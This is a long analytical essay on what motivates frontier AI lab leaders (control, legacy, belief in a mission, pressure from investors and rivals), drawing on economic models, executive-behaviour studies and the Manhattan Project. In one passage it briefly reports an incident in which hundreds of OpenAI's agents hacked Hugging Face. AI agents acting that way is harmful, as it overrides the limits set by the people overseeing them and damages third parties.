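A leader can still have honest reasons to resist a limit on their control. The board might be incompetent, or a government might use its power over the lab for political ends. A leader might also think that a veto on one lab would only let a less careful rival take the lead. Refusing a limit therefore doesn't prove that a leader loves power, and a leader who does might still accept a limit that takes away nothing they want. The informative limits are those that a leader can't undo alone, that apply even when the leader disagrees, and that don't depend on rivals accepting them too.

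By this standard, OpenAI's earliest plan was a weak limit. In November 2015 Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. But Altman, Musk and Sutskever would sit on that board, and a majority of the board would choose its two outside members. Musk's offer in September 2017 was weaker still, because he could have prevented the loss of control he promised. Sutskever and Brockman went further that month, offering to give up personal control and make themselves "easily firable". But they did so to keep Musk as a partner, and withdrew the offer when they realised how much power he might end up with.

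In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that democratic processes should settle the key decisions about AI and that labs should not make them alone. This would seriously limit him if he put it into practice, but he names no decision that OpenAI would hand over and nobody who could overrule him. He also says OpenAI may change its principles as it learns more. That same month he wrote that "we have to work within the democratic process", even though it would be slower than he would like. This commits him only to obeying laws that don't exist yet, although Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* called it a good instinct.

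Altman works under one formal limit, because OpenAI's nonprofit governs the company and he says it will continue to do so after a stock market listing. But when its board dismissed him in 2023, he was back within days. He has said that running Y Combinator taught him that powerful leaders can govern but can't rule (Sataua, 2026, *Sam Altman learned at Y Combinator that powerful leaders can govern*). That could describe a leader who accepts limits or one who has learned to work around them.

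Anthropic's arrangements fit both motives. The cofounders have protected themselves against ordinary shareholders, but they also let the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the board, and a board can normally dismiss a chief executive. This limit on their control is stronger than anything in Altman's statement of principles because named outsiders could overrule the founders. We would learn how strong it is only if the trustees and the cofounders disagreed about something important.

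### What the control view predicts

If leaders value control more than money, they should be willing to accept delays that cost revenue but don't threaten their position. Suppose a leader values being in charge of a leading lab at *C*. Releasing a model early adds *x* to their chance of keeping that position, but also adds *y* to the chance of an accident that ends it. Their expected gain is *xC* and their expected loss is *yC*, so they release early whenever *x* is greater than *y*.

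*C* cancels out, so a leader who is obsessed with power and one who mildly enjoys it make the same choice if they care about nothing else. The choice depends on how close the rivals are. If a delay would lower *x* by 1 percentage point and prevent a 2-point risk of an accident, the leader delays. If a rival is about to overtake them and the delay would lower *x* by 10 points, they release. They also ignore any harm to other people that leaves them in charge.

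One advantage of leaders wanting control rather than money is that it gives them more reason to think long term. A shareholder can sell before an accident happens, but a leader who hopes to still be running the company then has a selfish reason to prevent it.

The table compares a leader who wants control for its own sake with one who wants it only in order to refuse dangerous steps.

| Decision | Wants control for its own sake | Wants the power to refuse |
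|---|---|---|
| Delay a risky model while well ahead | Usually accepts | Accepts |
| Delay it when a rival is about to overtake | Usually releases | Delays, unless the rival's lead seems more dangerous |
| Give an outside board a veto over releases | Resists | Accepts, if the board seems competent |
| Hand over to an equally careful successor | Resists | Accepts |

The first decision can't distinguish the two leaders, although delaying when well ahead is the easiest kind of caution for a company to advertise. The other three are more revealing. The last is especially so, because replacing a leader with an equally careful person doesn't make a lab less safe.

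The control view and the pay explanation also predict different timing for risky releases. If leaders are motivated by pay, risky releases should cluster in the months before insiders can sell their shares. If leaders are motivated by control, the releases should cluster when a rival is catching up or when someone threatens to replace the leader, regardless of when insiders can sell.

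## The view that leaders want a place in history

A leader who already has enough money may still want to make a great discovery, or to be famous for making it. Paul Graham, the founder of Y Combinator and Altman's mentor, suggested this about Altman in March 2023. Lots of people work on things that won't make them richer once they have enough money, he said, according to Robison. (His other suggestion was that Altman likes power.)

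Wanting a place in history differs from wanting control because a leader could retire the day after the breakthrough and keep the fame, but would give up control. The view covers both recognition and curiosity, which can lead to different behavior. Recognition usually goes to whoever makes the breakthrough first, so a leader who wants it has to watch competitors. A curious leader mainly wants to know the answer, and may not mind if it takes longer or others share the credit.

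### What the leaders say

According to Dina, Altman told Vanity Fair in September 2026 that he does the job because it is so interesting and because he hopes to leave a mark. He gave similar reasons in 2023, though he has since reversed his view on equity. The consistency of these reasons makes them a little more believable, but they also flatter him, and he gave up nothing by repeating them.

Demis Hassabis, who cofounded DeepMind in 2010 and ran it until August 2026, has talked about discovery for longer than any other lab leader. DeepMind's early slogan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In August 2025 he told the Guardian that if he'd had his way, AI would have stayed in the lab for longer while researchers did more work like AlphaFold and "maybe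 cured cancer or something like that". The same year he called for an international AGI research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

When he was raising money from Musk in DeepMind's early years, he also described the company as a Manhattan Project and himself as a modern Oppenheimer, according to 虎嗅网's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese essay that draws on a biography and a documentary. The Manhattan Project was secret and rushed, so the comparison fits badly with CERN. But he was making a sales pitch to Musk, whose main concern was that AI should be in responsible hands.

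In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and the chief scientist of its owner, Alphabet. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reports that Hassabis planned to spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Hassabis told staff that AGI was close and that getting the next steps right was critical for humanity. Someone who cared mostly about control would be reluctant to hand over daily operations then, so the move suggests he cares more about science. However, Google's next flagship model was months late and several senior researchers had left for rivals, so he may not have chosen freely.

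Alphabet announced at the same time that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was also leaving, after 27 years, to cofound a company that aims to automate scientific research. Dean said that working outside a public company would leave room for decisions that weren't purely in the company's financial interest. However, founding a company can also make a scientist very rich.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued against leaders seeing themselves as historic figures. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he complained that AI company leaders often talk as if their mission were to bring about the future single-handedly, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thought it dangerous to see companies as shaping the world on their own. Anthropic's ownership structure is some evidence that he doesn't want all the credit, since the seven cofounders have nearly equal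 stakes and one vote each in the Founder LLC. But modesty can also help a person's reputation, and he predicts in the same essay that AI could fit a century of medical progress into a decade or less.

### Prize for the first, blame for the disaster

Wanting a place in history can make a leader hurry and focus on the short term, because credit goes to whoever is first and a rival could be first next month. It can also make a leader slow down and think further ahead, because blame for a disaster can last for centuries. Selling shares before an accident can limit a leader's financial loss, but not the damage to their reputation.

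A simple model shows which effect is stronger. Let *F* be the value the leader puts on being first and *B* the cost to them of lasting disgrace. They have a chance *h* of being first if they hurry and *w* if they wait. Hurrying also carries a chance *p* of a disaster, which would cancel any credit and bring the disgrace, while waiting is safe. The leader hurries when

(1 − *p*)*hF* − *pB* > *wF*,

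which is the same as

*B*/*F* < ((1 − *p*)*h* − *w*)/*p*.

The table sets the chance of disaster at 5% and shows how bad disgrace would have to be, compared with the prize, to make the leader wait.

| Position in the race | Chance of being first if they hurry | Chance of being first if they wait | Waits if disgrace outweighs the prize by more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far ahead | 95% | 90% | 0.05 to 1 |
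| Close race | 60% | 40% | 3.4 to 1 |
| About to be overtaken | 60% | 10% | 9.4 to 1 |

Suppose a leader thinks disgrace would be five times as bad as being first would be good. They would wait when far ahead or in a close race, but hurry when a rival was about to overtake them. Two leaders in the same position could choose differently, because the choice depends on how much each fears disgrace compared with how much they want to be first. In the control model, the strength of the leader's desire cancelled out.

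A leader has less reason to fear disgrace when the public may not know whom to blame. If several labs had released similar models, there might be only a one-in-four chance that the public would hold this leader responsible. The expected disgrace would then fall from five times the prize to 1.25 times, and the leader would hurry in the close race too.

In the model, *B* is zero for human extinction because nobody would be left to blame the leader. A leader in the close race then hurries whenever 0.6(1 − *p*) is greater than 0.4, so they would accept almost a one-in-three chance of extinction to raise their chance of being first from 40% to 60%. No real leader is likely to care only about fame, and the leader would die too. But concern for one's reputation protects much better against a disaster that leaves survivors to write about it than against extinction.

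It also matters whether leaders want recognition during their lives or after their deaths. The American chemist Thomas Midgley introduced leaded petrol and CFC refrigerants, and won the American Chemical Society's highest award in 1941. People now remember him mostly for the harm these products caused, but he never had to face that reputation over CFCs because he died in 1944, thirty years before chemists discovered that the refrigerants endangered the ozone layer.

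Careful leaders are also unlikely to get credit for preventing a disaster. If a lab delays a model and nothing goes wrong, outsiders can't tell whether the delay prevented a catastrophe or was unnecessary. A leader who wants to be remembered as responsible therefore has more reason to make their caution visible, for example by announcing that they have held a model back, than to do careful work that nobody will see.

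### Founders, award winners and narcissists

Researchers can't measure an executive's wish for a place in history directly, so the available studies use rough substitutes, such as whether the executive founded the company, has won awards or seems to be a narcissist.

Founders often see their company as their life's achievement, which could make them invest for the long term. Fahlenbrach (2009), in *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance*, studied 2,327 large listed US companies from 1992 to 2002, 361 of which had a founder as chief executive for at least part of that time. Research spending as a share of total assets was a little over one percentage point higher under founders than under later chief executives at the same company. The average was 5.3%, so founders spent about a fifth more. Their capital spending was about 38% higher, though that estimate was less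 precise.

An equal-weighted portfolio of the founders' companies would also have beaten its benchmark by 8.3% a year, or by 4.4% after Fahlenbrach controlled for many other differences, including how much of the company the chief executive owned. The remaining 4.4% suggests that the founders' shareholdings don't explain the whole effect.

Something other than legacy could still explain why companies spend more on research under their founders. Founders may be more comfortable with risk, or know their companies better. Companies may also spend less on research as they mature, which is often when founders leave. Founders also tend to stay at successful companies. Fahlenbrach tried to account for this by using facts fixed long before, such as whether the company had its founder's name when it went public, and these tests also found higher spending under founders.

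The result probably applies to investment at AI labs. It suggests that leaders like Altman and Amodei will spend heavily on distant goals even when they have little to gain financially. But a long-term investment at an AI lab is often a data centre for training a more powerful model, so a founder who is willing to wait for profits can still be in a hurry to reach AGI.

Winning recognition may also change how executives behave. *Superstar CEOs* (Malmendier and Tate, 2009) matched US chief executives who won awards from major national media organisations with others who had seemed about as likely to win but didn't. After the awards, the winners' companies did much worse than the others' on both share returns and operating performance. The winners received more pay, spent more time writing books and sitting on other companies' boards, and were more likely to manipulate their companies' reported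 earnings.

Malmendier and Tate found that performance didn't fall after executives won awards at companies where shareholders had strong rights. Anthropic gives ordinary shareholders weak rights by design, and OpenAI answers to a nonprofit, so both labs lack the protection that seemed to work in the study. Lab leaders have also received far more attention than most award-winning executives. But the study measured returns to shareholders, and a company can disappoint its shareholders because it is being careful. The finding on earnings is more relevant to safety. If admired executives are more willing to make their profits look better than they are, they might do the same with the results of safety tests, although nobody has shown this.

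Chatterjee and Hambrick studied executives with an inflated view of themselves and a constant need for admiration. In *It's all about me* (2007), they examined 111 chief executives in computer hardware and software between 1992 and 2004. They couldn't expect chief executives to fill in a personality test, so they used public signs of narcissism:

- how prominent the chief executive's photograph was in the annual report
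- how prominently the company's press releases featured them
- how often they said "I", "me" or "my" in interviews
- how much more they earned than the company's second-best-paid executive

The more narcissistic chief executives changed strategy more often and made more and larger acquisitions. Their companies had bigger wins and losses, but did no better or worse on average. These swings might not matter much to shareholders with many other investments, but they would matter a great deal at a frontier lab if the biggest losses fell on the public.

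In a follow-up, *Executive Personality, Capability Cues, and Risk Taking*, Chatterjee and Hambrick (2011) examined what makes such executives take risks, using one sample of 152 chief executives in the computer industry and another of 131 who had made major acquisitions. Most executives took bigger risks after their companies had done well. The highly narcissistic ones responded much less to company results, but media praise and awards made them especially bold. If the same holds in AI, favourable press coverage would encourage such a leader more than a failed safety test would slow them.

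The industry in these studies is close to AI, which strengthens the comparison. According to the American Management Association, the researchers expected narcissism to do more harm in more stable industries. But the way they measured narcissism is open to doubt, partly because companies' press offices influence some of the signs. The psychologist Pavlína Honsová also says in *Is a narcissistic boss an asset or a liability for a company*, an article from the Prague university VSE, that many studies of narcissistic executives rely on unreliable indirect measures. A review she coauthored found contradictory results across the field.

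The pay measure would be especially unreliable at OpenAI. Altman and Brockman received almost the same pay in 2023, so Altman would look like a modest chief executive whatever his personality. We can't tell from these averages whether any particular lab leader is a narcissist, and people can want a place in history without being narcissists.

One study gives a reason to doubt that leaders think much about posterity, even when they realise their time is limited. Aktas, Boone and colleagues (2019) looked at chief executives who had been diagnosed with a serious illness, or whose close relative had fallen ill or died. Their companies cut research and capital spending and paid out more cash to shareholders, whereas executives who cared about their legacy might be expected to invest more in the future. Exhaustion or grief could explain these changes as well as a shorter time horizon could, and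 few of these executives can have expected a place in history anyway.

### The Manhattan Project

The scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States during the Second World War, had almost no financial interest in the technology, since they drew salaries and had no shares to sell. If money were the main reason people press on with dangerous work, many of them should have been willing to stop once the original reason for the project had gone.

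J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory where scientists designed the first atomic bombs, said in 1954 that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and you argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded. He said this was how it had been with the atomic bomb.

Oppenheimer, however, was mainly explaining how his view of the hydrogen bomb had changed. In October 1949 he had chaired a committee of scientists that advised against a crash programme to build one, partly on moral grounds. In early 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked workable, and his opposition faded. Either design would have been just as destructive, so the change seems to support the idea that curiosity can overcome moral doubts.

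That reading calls for caution for two reasons. A workable American design meant that the Soviet Union could probably build a hydrogen bomb too, which was a serious argument for going ahead. Oppenheimer was also speaking at the hearing that led to the loss of his security clearance. His opposition to the hydrogen bomb counted against him there, so it was in his interest to suggest that he had objected to a poor design.

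Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project is a better test. Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Late that year the team's leader, James Chadwick, told him that the Germans had given up their own bomb project. Rotblat asked to leave, and did so on Christmas Eve. He is usually described as the only scientist who quit the Manhattan Project on moral grounds before the bomb was used. He later won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work against nuclear weapons.

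In 1985 Rotblat published an essay about why others had stayed. He wrote that the most common reason was scientific curiosity. These scientists wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others argued that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the work should have stopped, but feared that leaving would harm their careers. Rotblat wrote that the scientists who had thought about the question were a minority, and that most were content to let other people decide what to do with their work.

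Rotblat was describing the motives of people he disagreed with, so his account may be unfair to them. But Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos as a young physicist, said much the same about himself. In a 1981 BBC interview, he said he had joined because of the danger from Germany, and that when Germany was defeated it didn't occur to him to reconsider.

The Manhattan Project shows that removing financial incentives doesn't guarantee that people will stop working on a technology. It also separates curiosity from the desire for recognition better than any example in AI, because the work was secret and most of the scientists could expect no public credit while they did it. An AI lab leader who gives away their equity could still be as eager to see the next model work as the physicists were to see their test.

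The comparison between AI lab leaders and the Manhattan Project physicists fails in several ways. The army ran the project and the government decided how to use the bomb, whereas lab leaders decide when to release a model. The physicists were working during a war, and many had colleagues or relatives in danger, so patriotism and fear could have kept them at work without any curiosity. They also meant to build a weapon, while an AI catastrophe would more likely be an accident that also damaged the leader's own work, which gives the leader a stronger reason to prevent it. Lab leaders can also have a large financial interest, such as Brockman's stake of nearly $30 billion.

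Rotblat also had evidence that the main rival had given up, which no lab leader has had. Leaders who say they would prefer to go more slowly can still point to competitors who haven't stopped.

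## The view that leaders act on belief in a mission

Many lab leaders say that AI could be catastrophic and build it anyway. They usually argue that someone will build powerful AI soon regardless of what they do, so careful people should be at the front. A leader who believes this has a reason to race even if they own no shares and don't care about power or fame.

### From Altman's email to Amodei's essays

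Altman made this argument before OpenAI existed. In an email to Musk on May 25, 2015, published in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he wrote that anyone could "almost definitely not" stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the people who built it could earn as much as they would at a startup.

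A month later Altman described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it to empower individuals, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. He thought a future where many people had AI seemed safest. He also wanted to separate people's pay from their work to avoid conflicts of interest, as The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk* reports, and Musk agreed. But in November Musk objected that combining a nonprofit salary with stock in Y Combinator "muddies the alignment of incentives", according to emails that OpenAI published. The founders saw from the start that pay could distort the mission, but they disagreed about how to prevent it.

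In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence the technology's effects on society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. It also said it would stop competing with another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and help it if that project came close to building AGI first. But the charter did not assign anyone outside OpenAI to decide which projects qualified, so a leader who thought nobody else was careful enough would never find one that did.

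Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company's founders, who had left OpenAI, expected AI to matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and were not confident that it would go well. The company admitted that this might sound grandiose, since almost everyone who had said such things about their own work had been wrong, "often laughably so". It argued that safety researchers need the most capable models because some dangers may appear only in them.

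Dario Amodei's 2026 essays keep the basic argument but draw different conclusions from it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

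Then in September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic had tried to find a middle way by starting a "race to the top", in which companies would compete on safety, but over the previous few months he had become convinced that this was not enough.

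### Five claims

The argument for careful builders at the front depends on five claims:

1. Powerful AI will arrive soon even if this lab stops.
2. The size of the danger depends on who builds it and how.
3. This lab is more careful than the labs that would otherwise lead.
4. A lab has to be at the front to make AI safer.
5. The lab does not speed up its rivals so much that it cancels out the benefit.

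We can't test the first claim directly, because nobody can rerun history without a particular lab. The claim is fairly plausible for any one company, since several can now build similar models, but less plausible for all of them together. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. Amodei's call to slow down also assumes that people can control the pace of AI, even if they can't prevent its arrival.

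Outsiders can partly test the second and third claims by comparing how labs test their models and how often those models cause harm. But a good record may be partly luck. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) thought luck was part of the reason Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as the one in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Benton was leaving to join the independent evaluator METR. A leader's own opinion is weak evidence here, because nearly every leader will think their lab is more careful than the others.

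The fourth claim is also partly testable, because researchers could check whether the most useful safety findings came from people with access to frontier models and whether other labs adopted those findings. Andy Matuschak, a software researcher, complained in his notes on Anthropic's document that it did not explain why rivals would take notice of its safety work.

The fifth claim is the hardest to test, because it compares the race we have with one that never happened. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is *c* if a careful lab leads and *d* if a careless one does. A new careful lab raises the chance that a careful lab leads by *g*. It also adds *s* to the risk whoever leads, because more competition leaves everyone less time. The new lab makes the world safer only if

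*g*(*d* − *c*) > *s*.

If the risk is 10% under a careful leader and 20% under a careless one, and the new lab raises the chance of a careful leader by 40 percentage points, the lab removes 4 points of risk. However sincere its founders are, it does more harm than good if the extra competition adds more risk than that. If the careful leader is only slightly better, with a risk of 18%, the lab removes just 0.8 points.

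The history of the labs gives some reason to worry about *s*. Altman proposed OpenAI so that Google would not be the first to develop advanced AI, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI to build AI more carefully. Both groups wanted a safer outcome, but each added a competitor to the race.

### Speed as a moral duty

Other people believe just as sincerely that going slowly is wrong. Guillaume Verdon, who runs the hardware company Extropic, founded the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. Its followers want AI built as fast as possible. The investor Marc Andreessen made the moral case in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that any slowing of AI "will cost lives" and that letting people die when AI could have saved them was a form of murder.

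Accelerationists have a serious argument. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent a third of those deaths, a six-month delay would lead to 10 million more deaths, or about one for every 820 people now alive. But counting only people now alive, the delay would save lives on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.12 percentage points. Accelerationists therefore have to believe either that extinction is very unlikely or that extra time would hardly reduce the risk.

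Some people who build AI put the risk far above that level. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated it at more than 10% within the next decade. If a six-month delay removed only a tenth of a 10% risk, it would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, about eight times the threshold.

Amodei also sees reasons to move quickly. He wrote in September that his father had died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, and that he had survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. These are good reasons to hurry that have nothing to do with owning shares, and he gave them at the start of an essay arguing for a slower pace.

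### Why believers work for less

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models employees who care about their organisation's mission. In the model, a worker's effort determines the chance that a project succeeds. The employer can pay a bonus for success, but some workers also value success for its own sake, so the employer doesn't need to pay them as much.

Let *π* be what success is worth to the employer, *θ* what it is worth to the worker apart from pay, and *b* the bonus. All three are in millions of dollars. If the worker makes enough effort to succeed with probability *e*, the effort costs them *e*²/2. They therefore choose *e* = *b* + *θ*, the point at which a little more effort would cost as much as it gained them. The employer keeps *π* − *b* from each success, so on average it earns

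(*π* − *b*)(*b* + *θ*).

This is highest when *b* = (*π* − *θ*)/2, as long as *θ* is no larger than *π*.

Suppose success is worth $800,000 to the employer. A worker who cares only about money gets a bonus of $400,000 and succeeds 40% of the time. A worker who values success itself at $400,000 gets half that bonus and succeeds 60% of the time. The believer's average bonus is $120,000, compared with $160,000 for the other worker, and the employer's average profit more than doubles, from $160,000 to $360,000. (Staff at AI labs still earn a great deal because rivals compete to hire them, so the discount is relative to what someone with the same skills but no belief in the mission would demand.)

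The model explains why a mission is so useful to a company but not how careful the company will be, because "success" in the model is whatever the worker believes in. One leader might see the mission as making sure a careful lab builds AGI first, while another might see it as avoiding a catastrophe, no matter who builds AGI. Both would work hard for little money, but the first would put much of the extra effort into going faster.

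A leader's belief can also make pay less useful for encouraging caution. The more a leader values success, the smaller the bonus their employer pays them, falling to zero when they value it as much as the employer does. A board can't make such a leader more careful by threatening to cut a bonus they don't receive. OpenAI's board has a similar problem with Altman because he has no direct equity that it could tie to safety.

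Besley and Ghatak also found that matching workers to a mission can make an organisation resist change. People who joined a lab to build AI carefully might oppose both cutting its safety work and stopping development.

### The case against the doctrine, and Anthropic's answer

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and spent three years researching how to train AI models, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). He said Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

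Coxon's account shows how the doctrine can justify almost any race. Suppose three labs each think they are the most careful and the other two are careless. At most one can be right about being the most careful, but all three have a reason to go faster, and when they do, each sees the others' speed as more evidence that they are reckless.

Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months when he left, and he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he gave up shares that would have started vesting two months later. He still held equity in OpenAI, but he had criticised both companies. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners, and that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China could help people justify pushing ahead.

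Some of his colleagues largely agreed. Hubinger gave his extinction estimate in response to Coxon's post and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Few companies would advertise themselves with statements like these, so it is hard to dismiss Anthropic's warnings as marketing.

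Other critics object that the people who hold the doctrine profit from it. On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers say that Anthropic warns about AI that can improve itself "yet races to build it first", and that it uses "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

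The signers included Oliver Hart, the Nobel-winning economist who worked out with Grossman how private benefits of control affect takeovers. Verdon signed too, although he wants AI to go faster. According to the journalist Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said the signers were united by a fear of what a company might do once it had persuaded itself that everyone would be better off if it dominated.

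The variety of signers is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but it doesn't show whether the company is more careful than its rivals. The statement says those rivals are racing too. Some signers also have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for example, cofounded Musk's lab xAI and now runs another AI company.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, asked safety-minded researchers to leave the frontier labs. Bengio (2026) rejected both the argument that the United States must beat China and each company's belief that only it would use AI morally. In his view, no company or country is ready to build such systems safely, and the labs' safety work is not slowing the race enough. He accepted that researchers have real reasons to stay, since labs give them far more information and resources than they could get outside. He was also recruiting for his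 nonprofit, LawZero, which had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany but, he told readers, lacked "time, and people like you".

Defenders of Anthropic reply that if careful people leave, less careful ones will decide how to build AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes having to decide whether to work in the field at all. He concluded that the chance of disaster depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and that it was a mistake to think of it as fixed. Because many organisations can build powerful AI, it matters how carefully each one trains its models, how well it can look inside them, and whether it is willing, or required, to hold them back.

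Amodei also accepted much of Coxon's criticism. According to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." But Coxon had suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on making models more capable, whereas Amodei had written the day before that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The company officially responded that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry".

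Amodei's argument works if Anthropic is more careful than its competitors and its departure would not slow them down. If the chance of extinction were 30% with Anthropic in the race and 31% without it, staying would save 82 million lives on average, which is a very good reason to stay. But the same argument would justify staying if the figures were 90% and 91%, because it compares Anthropic only with its likely replacement and sets no level of risk at which everyone should stop. Bengio, by contrast, wrote that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable.

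The main disagreement is over whether there is a third option, in which governments or the labs together slow the race. If that brought the risk down to 10%, it would be far better than either 30% or 31%. Anthropic's defenders can argue that a leading lab has more influence over whether this happens. Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal, according to Karpf, and a lab with no frontier model would probably have got less attention. Karpf points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed slowing it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bengio doubts that enough regulation will arrive in time, even with the companies asking for it.

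### How money can shape a sincere belief

A leader can sincerely believe in a mission and still hold that belief partly because it benefits them. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people judge evidence in a way that favours the conclusion they want. They aren't lying, and they usually don't know they are doing it.

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) demonstrated the effect in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*. They gave pairs of students the file from a case in which an injured motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before negotiating a settlement, each predicted what a real judge would award, and the researchers paid a small bonus for accuracy.

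Both students read the same file, but their predictions differed more if they knew which side they were on before reading it. The motorcyclists then predicted awards about $18,600 higher than the drivers did, compared with a gap of about $6,900 when the students learned their sides afterwards. Pairs who knew their sides first failed to settle in 28% of cases, compared with 6% for the others. The students had a reason to be accurate, so most of the gap probably came from how they interpreted the evidence as they read it.

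The same comparison helps separate lab leaders' early beliefs from their later ones. Before he had a lab to run, Altman wrote that nobody could stop AI. Amodei was working on AI risks in 2016, years before Anthropic existed. Like the students who read the file first, they formed these basic beliefs before they had much to gain from them. But they were already running their labs when they had to decide whether those labs were careful enough and should keep going, and Amodei also owned billions of dollars of Anthropic's shares.

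Leaders' interests can most easily influence their judgement where evidence is weak, because people generally need a plausible reason to believe what they want to believe. The evidence is weakest for the fifth claim, that a careful lab does more good than harm by joining the race. In the earlier example, the new lab removed 4 points of risk. If it also added 5 points by speeding up its rivals, it would make the world slightly more dangerous. Suppose its founder slightly overestimates the risk from a careless lab in the lead, putting it at 25% rather than 20%. The founder would then calculate that the new lab removes 6 points of risk, more than the 5 it adds, and conclude that it should race.

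Matuschak criticised Anthropic's original document for saying nothing about the incentives of the founders, funders or staff. He wrote that all of them would have enormous reasons to speed up, and that if Anthropic thought it could resist these incentives, it needed to explain why at length.

According to Nolan, Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This is some evidence that money has not made people at the labs ignore the danger, because senior employees usually own more shares and should be less worried if money made people deny the risk. But their interests could still influence what they conclude from the risk. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone can decide that nobody should build it, or that they must build it before someone worse does, and only the second conclusion lets them keep their job.

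None of this shows that the doctrine is false. A person can gain from a true belief, and the critics' reasoning could be motivated too. Accelerationists who invest in AI or sell hardware for it have an interest in fast development, and a researcher who has just resigned has a reason to believe that leaving was right.

Taking away a leader's shares would not remove every interest that could distort their judgement. Bengio says he played down colleagues' warnings about AI for years because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He describes this as motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could continue the work he loved, and he doesn't mention money as a reason.

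## The view that investors, staff and rivals decide whatever the leader wants

A leader's motives affect safety only if the leader is free to act on them. Frontier labs need vast sums for computing, a few thousand employees whom rivals want to hire, and customers who can easily switch to another model. On this view, a leader who gives up too much revenue or speed soon loses funding, staff or the job. It would hardly matter whether Altman wants power or Amodei wants a safer world, because anyone in their position would have to make much the same choices.

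Investors pay for a lab's computing and can put pressure on its leader by refusing to pay for more. Employees with valuable shares can resist decisions that threaten their value, or leave. Rivals have no direct power over the leader, but a rival that releases a better model first can take the lab's customers, and investors and staff may follow.

### Pressure and selection

Some leaders may want to slow down but be unable to. Or people who want to slow down may never get the job, leaving it to people who could slow down but don't want to. The economist Armen Alchian made a general version of this second argument in 1950, when he pointed out that the companies that survive are the ones that make a profit, whatever their managers were trying to do.

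A small amount of selection at each step can have a large effect. In a hypothetical group of 100 new labs, half have cautious leaders and half have leaders who are willing to race. Each lab has to raise money four times, and each time a cautious leader has a 60% chance of success and a racing leader has a 90% chance. About six cautious leaders and 33 racing ones get through all four rounds, so only one in six of the survivors is cautious, even though no leader has changed their mind.

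Selection also starts before any investor is involved. People who think nobody should build advanced AI don't found AI labs, and some who come to that view after joining one leave, as Coxon did after four months at Anthropic.

If pressure decides everything, a more cautious successor would soon behave like the leader they replaced, whereas if selection is the main cause, a cautious outsider might run the lab quite differently. Selection doesn't always favour speed. Anthropic has attracted staff and customers partly through its reputation for safety, so competition for money and talent can sometimes reward a leader for being careful, or at least for appearing careful.

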